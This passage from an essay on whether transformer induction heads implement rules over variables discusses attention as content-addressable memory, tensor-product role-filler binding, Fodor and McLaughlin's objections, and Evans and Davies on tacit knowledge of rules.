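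Limited capacity is a less convincing explanation for the failure to repeat a single symbol with a vocabulary of 512,000. If Godey and Artzi are right that the network could represent the solution, it had enough capacity to copy every symbol but did not learn to. The network would then lack a general copying operation, rather than have one and lack the memory to use it.

The reply explains undertrained tokens least well. "SolidGoldMagikarp" takes up one position and one vector, so copying it needs no more memory than copying "cat". Two models with the same vocabulary can fail on different tokens because they trained on different text. Capacity may play a part, since Land and Bartolo found 3,161 failures in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma and 800 in the 7-billion version. Unused tokens are also easier to tell apart in larger Gemma 3 models. But in Boix-Adserà and colleagues' task,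 longer vectors made copying unseen tokens harder, which is the opposite of what happens when a computer gets more memory.

A better explanation for copying failures on undertrained tokens is that the fault lies outside the induction circuit. If a keyboard has a broken key, or two keys that send the same signal, we don't blame the copy instruction. The unused tokens in Gemma 3 are somewhat like two keys that send nearly the same signal. The models with frozen vectors support this explanation, because they could copy unseen tokens once the vectors stayed distinct. Tang and colleagues' repair also supports it, because it worked without changing the model's weights. The explanation also agrees with Elman's view that a completely new input node is like a new sense organ.

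Indistinct token vectors don't explain every copying failure. In Boix-Adserà and colleagues' task, the unseen token has a distinct vector, but the head still writes almost nothing useful for it because of a fault in the OV matrix. We don't know how often this happens in large language models, where thousands of other tokens have helped to train the same matrix.

With this excuse, the rule would apply to every vector that the rest of the model has prepared in the right way, rather than to every token in the vocabulary. That is still a very large class, and it includes many pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training. But whether a token in the model's own vocabulary belongs to this class depends largely on whether the model was trained on it, and Marcus introduced operations over variables specifically to describe systems for which that makes no difference.

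## Looking up by content and operating on any content

An induction head searches the text by content to find its target, while a rule over variables should work the same way whatever the content is. This gives us a reason to doubt that the head follows such a rule, even when the model has learned its tokens well.

### Sameness, similarity and copying

An induction head compares tokens and then copies one. In *Relations between Variables*, Marcus names "compare" and "copy" as instructions that a digital computer applies to whatever values it has stored, and he suspects that the brain has similar ones. Comparing two tokens requires access to their content, but the result depends only on whether they are the same. A person who can't read a script can still tell whether two words in it are the same.

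If we rename the tokens in a text one-to-one, matching tokens still match and different tokens still differ. No other relation between tokens is as robust, because any pair of different tokens can be renamed to any other such pair. A relation that survives every renaming must therefore hold for all pairs of different tokens or for none. So a head that selects only by sameness can be content-independent, even though it uses content to search.

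Renaming words does not preserve their similarity in meaning. For example, "cat" and "pet" are related, but the relation is lost if we replace "pet" with "seven" throughout a text. A head that selects what followed "pet" when the current token is "cat" must therefore depend on something it has learned about those two words.

How the head finds a token is separate from what it does with that token. It could choose a position by similarity and still copy whatever token is there, just as a photocopier reproduces any page, even one chosen for its topic.

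### Attention as a content-addressable memory

Attention closely resembles an older kind of memory called a Hopfield network, which stores patterns and can recover a whole pattern from a partial or noisy version. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, developed a version with the update rule

$$\xi^{\text{new}} = X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^\top \xi)$$

where the columns of $X$ are the stored patterns, $\xi$ is the cue, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the softmax favours the best match. This is also the formula for attention, with the keys as stored patterns and the query as the cue, except that an attention head returns the values that belong to the keys.

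Ramsauer and colleagues proved that one update is usually enough to retrieve a pattern and that the error shrinks exponentially as the pattern becomes easier to distinguish from the others. If several patterns are similar, the memory may return a blend of them. For example, in the hand-built circuit for x y z x, the right position had a score of 5 and the others 0. If x and y were similar enough for the position after y to score 4, the head would give only 72 per cent of its attention to y, the right token, and 27 per cent to z.

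The softmax also forces a head to attend somewhere even if it finds no match. In that case, heads usually attend to a "sink", such as the first token of the text, from which they read almost nothing. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) found that about 60 per cent of all attention in Mistral-7B went to sinks when the model processed novels.

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) explain in *Key-value memory in the brain* that a strictly content-addressable memory compares the cue directly with the item to be retrieved. Transformers instead compare the cue with a key, which is separate from the value they retrieve. In the ideal induction circuit, the key at "sat" in "The cat sat" records "cat", and the value records "sat". The head searches for "cat" and returns "sat", so the token it copies plays no part in the search. The head can therefore find its target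 by content and copy it regardless of which token it is.

### The argument from table lookup

Someone could still object that looking things up is not following a rule:

1. Looking something up in a table is not an operation over variables.
2. Attention looks things up.
3. Induction heads work by attention.
4. So induction heads do not perform an operation over variables.

The first premise comes from Marcus. In his example, a table pairs 1 with Adam, 2 with Eve, 3 with Cain and 4 with Abel. A person can use it to find the name for 3 but not for 5. Marcus contrasts algebraic rules with "finite tables of memorized facts" and with relationships between specific instances. The second premise is also true, at least in the sense used in the last few paragraphs. The conclusion follows only if "looking up" has the same meaning in both premises, which we can test on four cases.

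| Case | What links A to B | When the link forms | Can it link a pair that never occurred in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of word pairs in the weights | An entry for that pair | During training | No |
| Table filled in during reading | An entry made when B follows A in the text | During reading | Yes |
| Computer memory read by address | B is stored at an address that the program uses for A | When the program runs | Yes |
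| Induction circuit | A record of A at B's position | During reading | Yes, if the model can match A and copy B |

A table of how often each token follows another, covering about 2.5 billion possible pairs, is clearly the kind that Marcus excludes. It also could not do what an induction head does, even for familiar words, because it always makes the same prediction after "cat", whether "cat sat" or "cat slept" appeared earlier in the text.

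**A table filled in during reading.** Gershman and colleagues describe a memory that starts as a matrix of zeros. For each new pair of a key $k_n$ and a value $v_n$, written as rows of numbers, it adds the product $k_n^\top v_n$ to the matrix. A query $q$ then retrieves

$$qM = q\sum_n k_n^\top v_n = \sum_n (q k_n^\top)\, v_n$$

The right-hand side is attention without the softmax. It sums the values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. If the keys are one-hot vectors for the previous token, then reading x y z stores "x, then y" and "y, then z" in the table, and querying with x retrieves y.

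Marcus's exclusion does not seem to apply to this table. Although each entry relates two specific tokens, none comes from training, and the procedure for adding and retrieving entries is the same for every pair. Marcus thinks minds need this sort of memory. He borrows the example of a driver who usually parks in lot L but parked in lot E today. Later, the driver may start walking towards L out of habit, but can remember parking in E after doing so only once. Marcus suggests that the circuitry behind such memories could also store the values of variables.

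A computer's memory is also a finite table, which pairs addresses with contents. To copy one variable's value to another, the computer has to look up the first variable. This copying is Marcus's standard example of an operation over variables, so if his exclusion covered every lookup, it would rule out his own example too.

In the induction circuit, the previous-token head fills in a table as the model processes text, and the induction head looks up entries in it. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) describes a neural network with an external memory and a similar operation, in which the network finds a location by its content and then moves to the next one. GPT-2's position-based version of the induction circuit follows the same order. In the more common version, the shift happens before the lookup, because the previous-token head records each token at the position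 after it.

Marcus's exclusion therefore applies only to the first case. In the objection's first premise, "looking up" refers to a set of memorised pairs, but in the second premise it refers to a procedure that retrieves any pair.

The induction circuit differs from a computer in how it addresses values. Graves and colleagues point out that a program can multiply $x$ by $y$ whatever their values are, because each variable has its own address. In the induction circuit, tokens serve as addresses. If "cat" occurs twice with different successors, both successors have the same address, and the head needs another way to choose between them. Graves and colleagues consider addressing by content more general, since the content of a location can include its address. In their experiments, however, some kinds of generalisation required built-in addressing by location.

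*Similarity and rules* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) draws a distinction that is less favourable to induction heads. It defines applying a rule as strictly matching an item to a more abstract description, as when we classify an animal as a dog because it barks and is furry. Judging by similarity means partially matching the item to stored examples. The paper calls a system a "memory bank" if it matches strictly, but only against stored items as specific as the new one. An induction head resembles a memory bank in that it matches "cat" with an earlier "cat", but the term describes only the stored pairs. The procedure that stores and retrieves them also works on pairs the model has never encountered, which a fixed memory bank cannot do.

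Hahn and Chater also require a rule-based system to contain a representation of its rule, so a procedure built into the machinery doesn't count. An induction head would probably fail this requirement, but so would a computer's built-in copy instruction. Marcus, like Fodor and Pylyshyn, allows rules to be part of the wiring instead.

### Approximate matches

The argument so far applies to an ideal circuit that selects by sameness alone, but heads in large models do not always select this way. Crosbie and Shutova examined the five best prefix-matching heads in Llama-3-8B on lists of word pairs, such as a fruit followed by an animal. At a fruit, one of these heads attended to the words that had followed other fruits. If we replaced some of the fruits with numbers throughout the text, the head would presumably attend elsewhere, so its selection depends on content. Concept induction heads also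 depend on what words mean, but they are mostly different heads from those that copy random tokens.

Oskin studied how heads in Mistral-7B distribute attention among earlier occurrences of the same token in four novels. Averaged over all heads, a token that followed a one-token match received 1.71 times as much attention as other tokens at the same distance. The ratio was 3.80 after a two-token match and 4.6 after a match of three or more tokens. In one head, it rose from 21 after a one-token match to 176 after a two-token match. As we saw with the small two-layer model, a rule over variables can include a preference for longer matches.

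But match length did not explain all the choices. Oskin selected 16 heads that were especially useful for copying from at least 65 tokens back and compared them with a program that always chose the occurrence with the longest match. The heads and the program chose the same occurrence about half the time. In about a tenth of cases, the heads led to the right prediction and the program did not. In those cases, the heads usually chose an occurrence where the preceding token did not match. For example, they copied "coach" from "to tell the coach" to continue "to pay the", apparently because both phrases came from the same scene.

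These heads still needed an exact match for the current token, "the", and similarity seems to have influenced only which match they attended to. Oskin also warns that the comparison selects for cases with little overlap, and did not measure how common such cases are in general.

Exact words seem to matter more at longer distances. Oskin hid facts in long documents and asked models about them. When the question described the item without using the same words, the models answered correctly at least nine times in ten if the item was 1,000 tokens back, but almost never if it was 32,000 tokens back. Mistral-7B still succeeded about nine times in ten at the longer distance when the question contained the exact word. These tests concern whole models, but they suggest that lookup by similarity is mostly a short-range ability.

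### Competition from learned associations

Even if an induction head finds and copies the right token, the rest of the model may favour another. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 500 common English words in random order, then repeated the word from the middle of the list. They averaged the results over 5,000 orders because a model might predict "sky" after "blue" wherever the two words appeared.

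Most of the models gave the highest probability to the word that had followed the repeated one, but that probability was low. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, it was 4.3 per cent with only the strongest induction head disabled and 1.4 per cent with 100 disabled. Llama-3.1-8B hardly favoured the right word to begin with. When Bajaj and colleagues disabled 100 other heads at random, the right word became more probable in every model except one version of Gemma. They suggest that some of those heads normally counteract the induction heads.

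This kind of competition is compatible with a rule. Marcus believes that English speakers have a rule that adds "-ed" to any verb, and that memory for irregular verbs can suppress it, so we say "sang" instead of "singed". For him, the output of the rule itself must be "unaffected by similarity". For an induction head, we should therefore examine what the circuit adds to the logits as well as what the model finally predicts.

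Learned associations could also leak into the rule that the circuit itself implements. The score for each position includes both the part that matches the record of A and the term $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, which compares the current token directly with the token that the head might copy. In an ideal circuit, this term would be constant. If training makes it larger for "blue" and "sky" than for "blue" and "seven", the head will attend to "sky" more readily.

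### Choosing among several earlier successors

When A has had several different successors, the ideal circuit attends to them equally. *Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2025) tested real models by repeating one token at regular intervals, with random tokens in between. Every successor became more probable, but not equally. Mistral favoured the later ones, while Gemma favoured those in the middle when there were few repetitions and later ones when there were many.

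They then placed the repeated token in five short sequences, each with a different token before and after it, and ended the text with the first two tokens of one sequence. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma mostly gave the highest probability to the third token of that sequence, although the third tokens of the other four sequences often became slightly more probable too. Disabling the strongest induction heads often made the models worse at distinguishing between these five tokens.

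Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, found that induction heads differ in how they divide attention among earlier matches. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row and examined a group of induction heads in one layer. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. A fourth also spread its attention over all the repetitions, but included the tokens around each match. When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the words of the third repetition, the third and fourth heads almost ignored it.

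In another test, Saanum and Schulz scrambled the phrase in three different ways and repeated each version three times in a mixed order. Each word had a different successor in each version. Most of the heads attended mainly to successors from the version that the model was currently reading. The head that included surrounding tokens attended to all versions equally at first and began to favour the current one only after three repetitions. They infer that this head adapts to the text, perhaps by using information about earlier prediction errors.

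A rule over variables could produce much of this. The three versions differed only in word order, so a head that preferred longer matches would tend to find the right one. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) also showed how a three-layer transformer can work out from a text which earlier tokens are relevant to the next one. With enough text, its choice approaches the statistically best one. None of this requires the model to treat particular tokens differently. However, Saanum and Schulz tested only one model on one phrase of real English, so we cannot tell whether the heads would behave the same way with arbitrary tokens.

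### How much leakage a rule can tolerate

We can sort these effects by whether renaming the tokens would change them. A preference for recent occurrences or longer matches would stay the same, so it only makes the rule more complicated. Competition from other parts of the model would change, but it affects whether the rule determines the prediction, not what the rule is. Only leakage inside the circuit counts directly against a rule over variables.

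Some leakage of this kind is harmless. Suppose a text contains one exact match and $n$ similar tokens, and the exact match scores $\Delta$ higher than each of them. If we ignore all other tokens, the exact match gets more than half of the attention when $\Delta > \ln n$. With 20 similar tokens, a difference of about 3 is enough. The head might give 90 per cent of its attention to the right position for some tokens and 60 per cent for others, but it would still follow the same rule if it copied the right token in both cases.

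We shouldn't call the circuit a rule if similar tokens often beat exact matches, or if its success depended on how strongly A and B were associated in training. The pattern of failures matters as well as their number. A few tokens that the circuit handles differently, such as the curly apostrophe, would be exceptions to a rule, like irregular verbs. If success declined gradually as pairs became less like those in training, we should call the circuit a similarity-based memory, even if it was right most of the time.

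The success of induction heads on random strings is good evidence against that kind of gradual decline in matching, because most of the pairs in those strings are new. Crosbie and Shutova's results with fruits are harder to interpret. The induction rule covers only exact repetitions, so a head that attends to similar words when there is no exact match goes beyond the rule without breaking it. To find out whether exact matches take priority over similar ones, we would have to put "apple" and "pear" in the same text, each followed by a different token, and see which of those tokens the head attends to at the next "apple".

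## Whether previous-token information binds a filler to a role

When "cat" appears again, an induction head can find the earlier "sat" because the residual stream at "sat" records that "cat" came just before it. Millière and Buckner compare this record to a variable, and Marcus requires a system with variables to bind instances to them. But the residual stream could hold information about both tokens without binding anything. If it held only the sum of their embeddings, it would be the same after "cat sat" as after "sat cat", so it wouldn't show which token came first.

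### Roles, fillers and tensor products

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) developed a general method for binding in neural networks, partly in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He divides a structure into roles and the items that fill them. At the second position of "cat sat", for example, "sat" fills the role of current token and "cat" that of predecessor. A role-filler binding records which item fills which role and lets us recover each item.

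Smolensky represents every filler by a vector $f$ and every role by a vector $r$. Their binding is the tensor product $f r^\top$, a table that contains each number in $f$ multiplied by each number in $r$. A whole structure is the sum of its bindings. Suppose "cat" is (1, 2), "sat" is (3, 1), the current role is (1, 1) and the predecessor role is (1, −1). At the second position of "cat sat", we get

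$$\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

For "sat cat", the same calculation gives a different table, with 4 and −2 in the top row and 3 and 1 in the bottom row. To find out what fills a role, we multiply the table by the role's vector and divide by that vector's squared length, which is 2 here:

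$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

The predecessor is "cat". This method of unbinding is exact because the two role vectors are at right angles. Smolensky proved that exact unbinding is also possible with other role vectors, as long as none of them is a weighted sum of the rest. We then read each role with a vector whose dot product is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with all the others.

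If the role vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each filler gets its own column. The separate blocks in the hand-built circuit for x y z x are an example of this arrangement. Smolensky compares such arrangements to the registers of a computer.

### The two roles in the residual stream

Suppose the previous-token head attends only to the position before, and let $M$ be its OV matrix. Leaving aside other heads and information about position, the residual stream at position $t$ is then

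$$h_t = e(x_t) + M e(x_{t-1})$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding of token $x$. To see how this relates to a tensor product, we can first bind the same two tokens in Smolensky's way, with $r_c = (1,0)$ for the current token and $r_p = (0,1)$ for the predecessor:

$$T_t = e(x_t)\,r_c^\top + e(x_{t-1})\,r_p^\top$$

This table has one column for each token. Now let $L$ be the operation that multiplies the second column by $M$ and adds it to the first:

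$$L(T_t) = T_t r_c + M\,T_t r_p = e(x_t) + M e(x_{t-1}) = h_t$$

Since $L$ is linear, the residual stream is a linear image of a sum of two tensor products. Matrices rather than vectors now mark the roles. The current token passes through the identity matrix, and its predecessor passes through $M$.

If an embedding has $d$ numbers, $L$ compresses $2d$ numbers into $d$, so Smolensky's guarantee for $T_t$ does not carry over to $h_t$. A linear readout can still recover both tokens exactly for every pair if $M$ preserves all the information in the embeddings and maps them into a subspace that shares only the zero vector with their original subspace.

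The induction head's key matrix reads the sum as

$$W_K h_t = W_K e(x_t) + W_K M e(x_{t-1})$$

If $W_K$ sends every current-token embedding to zero but preserves what $M$ has written, the key depends only on the predecessor. The key matrix has then unbound the predecessor in a form that the query can match, and this match helps determine where the head attends. The OV matrix determines what the head writes, so it has to do the opposite, keeping $e(x_t)$ and discarding $M e(x_{t-1})$.

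The circuit that Muşat and colleagues found in their small trained transformer comes close to this, because its previous-token head wrote into its own subspace. The second head could pass on the predecessor along with the copied token, but the predecessor would arrive in another subspace, and the output layer mainly read the copied token.

### When the roles overlap

Smolensky also calculated that if two role vectors are not at right angles, reading a role with its own vector gives the right filler plus some of the other one. For role vectors of equal length, the share of the wrong filler, which he calls intrusion, is the cosine of the angle between them.

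To add intrusion to the x y z x circuit, suppose $M$ writes each predecessor in a direction that has a cosine of 0.6 with that token's own embedding, the key matrix reads along that direction, and the query still represents only x. The final x gives y a score of 5, as before, because x precedes y. But it also gives a score of 3 to each of the two positions where x is the current token. Attention to y falls from 98 to 78 per cent, and the two x's get 21 per cent between them.

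If the OV circuit reads the current role with the same intrusion, it also copies some of the predecessor, so at y's position the head writes y plus 0.6 of x. The model's probability for y then falls from above 99.9 per cent to about 74 per cent, and almost all the rest goes to x.

The key matrix can avoid this by reading only the part of the predecessor's direction that is perpendicular to the current token's. That part has 0.8 of the full length, so the matrix has to scale it up by 1.25 to return the scores to 5, 0, 0 and 0. This scales up any noise in the stream by the same factor. With a cosine of 0.99, the factor would be about 7, and with complete overlap the perpendicular part would have zero length, so the matrix could not read it at all.

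A real model has less room than this example. With 50,000 token embeddings in a residual stream of a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions, every direction may carry some information about the current token. If so, training can keep the intrusion small but cannot remove it.

### Telling "A B" from "B A"

A record of two tokens should meet three conditions before we call it a binding:

- The same filler can take either role.
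- Both fillers can be recovered.
- Later processing uses the difference between the roles.

The circuit meets the first condition because the same embedding of A can enter the stream directly or through $M$. After "A B", the stream at the second position is $e(B) + Me(A)$. After "B A", it is $e(A) + Me(B)$. The difference between them is

$$(I-M)\,(e(B)-e(A))$$

The two orders therefore give the same vector only if $M$ leaves the difference between the embeddings unchanged. If $M$ were the identity matrix, this would happen for every pair. If the head subtracted A from B, as one hypothesis about compression suggests, the two orders would give opposite vectors, but "A A" would give the zero vector whatever token A was.

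The second condition is harder to assess. Matching needs less precision than copying, so the record of the predecessor may be only a rough copy. A computer program can usually print a variable's value as well as compare it with another value. Success on random strings shows that models can match most predecessors, but it doesn't show that they could output those predecessors from the record.

For the third condition, the usual test with repeated random strings already distinguishes an ordered record from an unordered one. Suppose the string contains P A F and the current token is A again. An unordered record would contain P and A at A's old position, and A and F at F's position. A head matching on A would attend to both positions equally and promote A as much as F. Induction heads attend to F, so their attention must depend on the order.

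This does not show that every induction head uses a record of the preceding token. GPT-2's position-based circuit links tokens through their positions, so the residual stream at F need not contain A. Smolensky's terms cover both mechanisms, because he allows roles defined by position, such as "first in the string", and roles defined by neighbours, such as "preceded by A".

Positional roles can be ambiguous when one vector holds several structures. Smolensky's example is the pairs ab and cd. The sum of their representations records that a and c came first and b and d second, which is equally true of ad and cb. If a transformer pooled the current and predecessor roles of its whole text in one vector, that vector would likewise fail to distinguish "cat sat" and "dog slept" from "cat slept" and "dog sat". Transformers avoid this by keeping a separate vector at each position. The separation of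 positions therefore helps bind fillers to roles, much as separate cells do in a computer's memory.

### One role and no nesting

"Predecessor" is a single fixed role, and arguably a poor substitute for the roles that matter in thought. In "the girl never loves John", the word before "loves" is "never", but the girl fills the role of lover. This limits what the circuit can tell us about Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity, which concerns who loves whom, not which words are adjacent.

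But when the head looks something up, it has many more roles available. The table that a memory fills in during reading, with keys for predecessors and values for current tokens, is

$$\sum_t v(x_t)\,k(x_{t-1})^\top$$

This is another tensor product representation. The filler is B, and the role is "what came after A". Each token in the vocabulary can define such a role, including one that has never preceded B. Smolensky points out that a value bound to one variable can itself serve as a variable, and A does so here, since it fills the predecessor role at B's position and then becomes the cue for finding B.

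The binding is also not recursive. Its filler is always a single token, whereas Smolensky's method can bind a whole structure into a role of a larger one. Transformers can go a little further by using more layers. If a later head with OV matrix $M'$ also attends one position back, it adds

$$M'e(x_{t-1}) + M'M\,e(x_{t-2})$$

so the product $M'M$ marks the token two places back. Each further level needs another layer and its own learned matrix, while a classical program can apply one operation at every level until it runs out of memory. That is a good reason not to treat previous-token heads as a general system for representing sentences. It matters less for the induction rule, which has two variables whose values have no parts.

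### Whether superposed tokens do causal work

*Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (Fodor and McLaughlin, 1991; first published 1990), a reply to Smolensky, questions whether tensor products contain fillers at all. Fodor and McLaughlin require a classical representation's constituents to be present whenever the whole is (Aydede, *Language of Thought*, 1997). The sentence "Jack loves Jill", for example, contains the word "Jack". The table for "cat sat" contains 4, 2, 3 and −1, but none of its rows or columns is the vector for "cat" or "sat". Fodor and McLaughlin argue that absent constituents cannot cause anything, and that no process can be sensitive to them.

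They add that a vector has no unique decomposition. We could split the table for "cat sat" into infinitely many other pairs of tables. Guarini (1996) replies in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* that the network's wiring determines which decomposition matters. A classical machine also needs some mechanism that divides "Jack loves Jill" into words rather than into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". In the induction circuit, the key and OV matrices determine which decomposition matters.

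Interventions on trained models test this more directly. Ablating previous-token heads in Pythia 1B gives weak evidence that their output matters. Causal scrubbing of the small two-layer model gives more specific evidence, because its induction heads kept most of their contribution when their keys depended only on the copied predecessor. The predecessor therefore causally affects the induction heads, although the model adds it to everything else in the residual stream.

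There is also a mathematical reason to doubt the objection. Suppose a model keeps its two tokens in separate registers, where they are literally present. We can rotate the residual stream so that every number in it depends on both tokens, and rotate all the matrices that read from it and write to it to match. In an attention-only model without normalisation, this leaves every attention score and every prediction unchanged. If the tokens helped cause the predictions before the rotation, it is hard to see why they would not do so afterwards.

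Even if the causal objection can be answered, Fodor and Pylyshyn may still be right in their larger claim that such a network merely implements a classical system. Aydede argues that a network has a language of thought if it really has structure and its processes are sensitive to that structure. On this view, whether the parts appear explicitly is a detail of implementation.

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, thinks networks can sometimes escape this conclusion. He trained one network to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" into 13 numbers, and another to turn the compressed form of an active sentence into the compressed form of its passive. After training on 75 sentences, the second network correctly transformed all 50 remaining sentences without extracting the names or the verb. Chalmers concedes that a system that always begins by extracting the constituents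 is essentially implementing classical processing.

By his standard, the induction circuit looks like an implementation, since its key and OV matrices each extract one token before the head compares or copies anything. Guarini would disagree, because he counts a process as classical only if the constituents are explicitly present. But that criterion seems too strict for this circuit, because a rotation would change our verdict without changing what the circuit does.

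Ablations cannot answer a further objection from Fodor and McLaughlin. They want an explanation of why minds must be systematic, and they say that connectionist architecture would equally allow a network that could represent $aRb$ only if it could also represent *The Last of the Mohicans*. A trained induction circuit uses one matrix $M$ and one set of embeddings for every pair, so a model that can record A before B can normally record B before A. But $M$ is learned in training, and the transformer architecture does not guarantee that it will work well for all tokens. Chalmers replies that we should ask whether the same ability would develop under other reasonable conditions, not whether someone could wire a network without it.

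### Binding in a transformer built by hand

The same ideas can support much more than copying the next token. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues designed a modified transformer that fills in templates from a single example. For instance, it is given the passive sentence "the program was translated by a compiler" and its logical form, "translated (a compiler, the program)", and must then convert "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" into "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". It must also do this with strings of meaningless symbols, where knowledge of English cannot help.

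Smolensky and colleagues wrote the procedure as a production system, a program made up of conditions and actions. Each position in the text has several variables, such as its symbol and the part of the template it belongs to, each with its own subspace of the residual stream. In each layer, the match between queries and keys tests a condition, and the value vectors carry out an action by setting variables. A compiler turns the program into weights, so the function of every connection is known. They also proved that programs in their language can compute anything a computer can.

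We could write the induction rule as a single production in this style. If the symbol before an earlier position matches the current symbol, the production outputs the symbol at that earlier position. Smolensky and colleagues describe patterns like induction heads as part of the core of their own program, but their versions match exactly and can also match abstract labels, such as a place in a template. An ordinary induction head only raises a token's probability.

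In the appendices to the journal version, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) show that the variables don't need separate registers. If the role vectors are at right angles and all vectors have length 1, the match between a query and a key with $m$ filled roles is

$$q \cdot k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i \cdot f_i'$$

where $f_i$ and $f_i'$ are the fillers of role $i$ in the query and the key. The result is 1 only if every role has the same filler in both. This formula compares like with like, whereas an induction head has to compare the current token with earlier tokens' predecessors. Its query and key weights must therefore first put the two tokens into the same role. Without that step, the head would find the old "cat" instead of "sat".

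Their network also has a way to change a variable's value. With $O$ for the table of current bindings, written with one row per role when the roles are one-hot, the update is

$$O \rightarrow O + r^\top(f - rO)$$

which removes the old filler of role $r$ and inserts $f$. The simple previous-token head only adds. It can fill an empty predecessor role, but if the role already had a filler, the result would be a mixture of the two.

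The framework shows that transformers of this kind could process symbols through role-filler binding. Smolensky and colleagues hypothesize that training produces the same mechanism, but they leave that to be tested. Their network's attention also selects exactly one position, unlike the softmax attention of ordinary models.

### Linking names to values

Some trained models bind items that are not neighbours. Wu, Geiger and Millière's *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) cites earlier work by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, who found that language models use "binding ID" vectors to associate entities with their attributes. If a text states that Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome, Alice and Paris can share one tag while Bob and Rome share another. In the induction circuit, the tag on a token B is the token A before it. This requires no extra label,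 but if "cat" appears twice with different next tokens, both of those tokens have the same tag, whereas separate binding IDs could distinguish them.

Wu and colleagues studied how such an ability develops. They trained a 12-layer transformer on short programs containing lines such as "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q". At the end of each program, the model had to give the value of a variable that could be up to four assignments away from a number. The programs also included other chains of assignments as distractors. A single induction-style lookup could find that z equals q, but the model then had to look up q to find b, and b to find 8. Each value before the number becomes the next variable to look up, as Smolensky's account allows.

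At first the model learned only to answer with a number, and it was right about 12 per cent of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent because it learned to give the number from the first or second line, where the answer often was. Much later its accuracy rose again, and the final model answered more than 99.9 per cent of new programs correctly.

To find out how the model did this, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain, recorded the model's internal activity, and inserted parts of that activity while the model ran the original program. If the model then gave the new number, the inserted part carried the value. In many programs, the value moved along the right-hand sides of the relevant assignments towards the question. One attention head took part in both the second and the third step, so the two steps shared some machinery.

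This is better evidence for binding than ablation alone, because replacing one value with another changes the answer in a predictable way. But the mechanism varied. In programs with more than one step, if the answer was on the first line, the model moved the number straight to the question in an early layer, as its old shortcut would suggest. In the longest chains, the method could trace the value only partway. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model built its general mechanism on top of its shortcuts and used that mechanism to override the shortcuts when they failed, so even a nearly perfect score does not mean that every answer came from following the bindings.

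## Whether the circuit has tacit knowledge of a rule

A model that correctly repeats every random string conforms to the rule "after A B … A, predict B". It also conforms to a list of 2.5 billion narrower rules, one for each pair of tokens. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this kind of problem in 1970 against the linguist Noam Chomsky, who had explained people's speech by their tacit knowledge of a grammar. Many sets of rules can fit the same speech, and if a speaker cannot state any of them, it is hard to see what makes one set the speaker's own.

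The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies argued that whether a system has tacit knowledge of a rule depends on what causes its behaviour. Two systems with the same outputs can have tacit knowledge of different rules, because one may produce all its outputs with a single mechanism while the other uses a separate mechanism for each.

### A language of 100 sentences

Evans set out his answer in 1981 with an invented language of ten names and ten predicates. The name "a" refers to John and "b" to Harry, while "F" means "is bald" and "G" means "is happy". Every sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences, and "Fa" means that John is bald. At least three theories give the right meaning for all of them:

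- The list theory has 100 axioms, one per sentence.
- The word theory has 21 axioms: one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for how a predicate combines with a name.
- The predicate theory has 20 axioms. It has no general axiom for combination, because each predicate's axiom covers how that predicate combines with any name.

Evans took an axiom to describe a disposition, as Wright (1986) explains in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* Someone tacitly knows that "a" refers to John if, on hearing "a" with any predicate they understand, they judge the sentence true just when the predicate applies to John. For Evans, a disposition is a real state of the person that causes these judgements. A speaker who knows the list theory has 100 such states, while one who knows the word theory has only 20. Under the word theory, each sentence involves two states, and each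 state helps to cause the response to ten sentences.

This difference has observable consequences. If the word theory is right, people who have learned "Fa" and "Gb" should understand "Fb" without being taught it. A brain injury that destroys their understanding of "Fa" should also tend to affect their understanding of the other sentences that contain "F", or "a", or both.

Davies developed this into a general requirement, the mirror constraint, which says that the causal structure of a system must match the derivational structure of the theory we say it knows. If a theory derives the meanings of ten sentences from one axiom, one state must help cause the responses to all ten. In a 1990 paper on neural networks, Davies calls such a state or mechanism a causal common factor, meaning one component that mediates all the input-output transitions that share a pattern.

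Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, places tacit knowledge between mere conformity to a rule and explicit representation of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* illustrates mere conformity with a cyclist who rounds a corner in accordance with complicated equations but does not need to know them. A program that answers a question by retrieving the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" from a database uses an explicit representation. Tacit knowledge does not require a stored sentence, but it does require the system to contain the right pattern of causes as well as behave correctly.

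### Why patterns of loss can mislead

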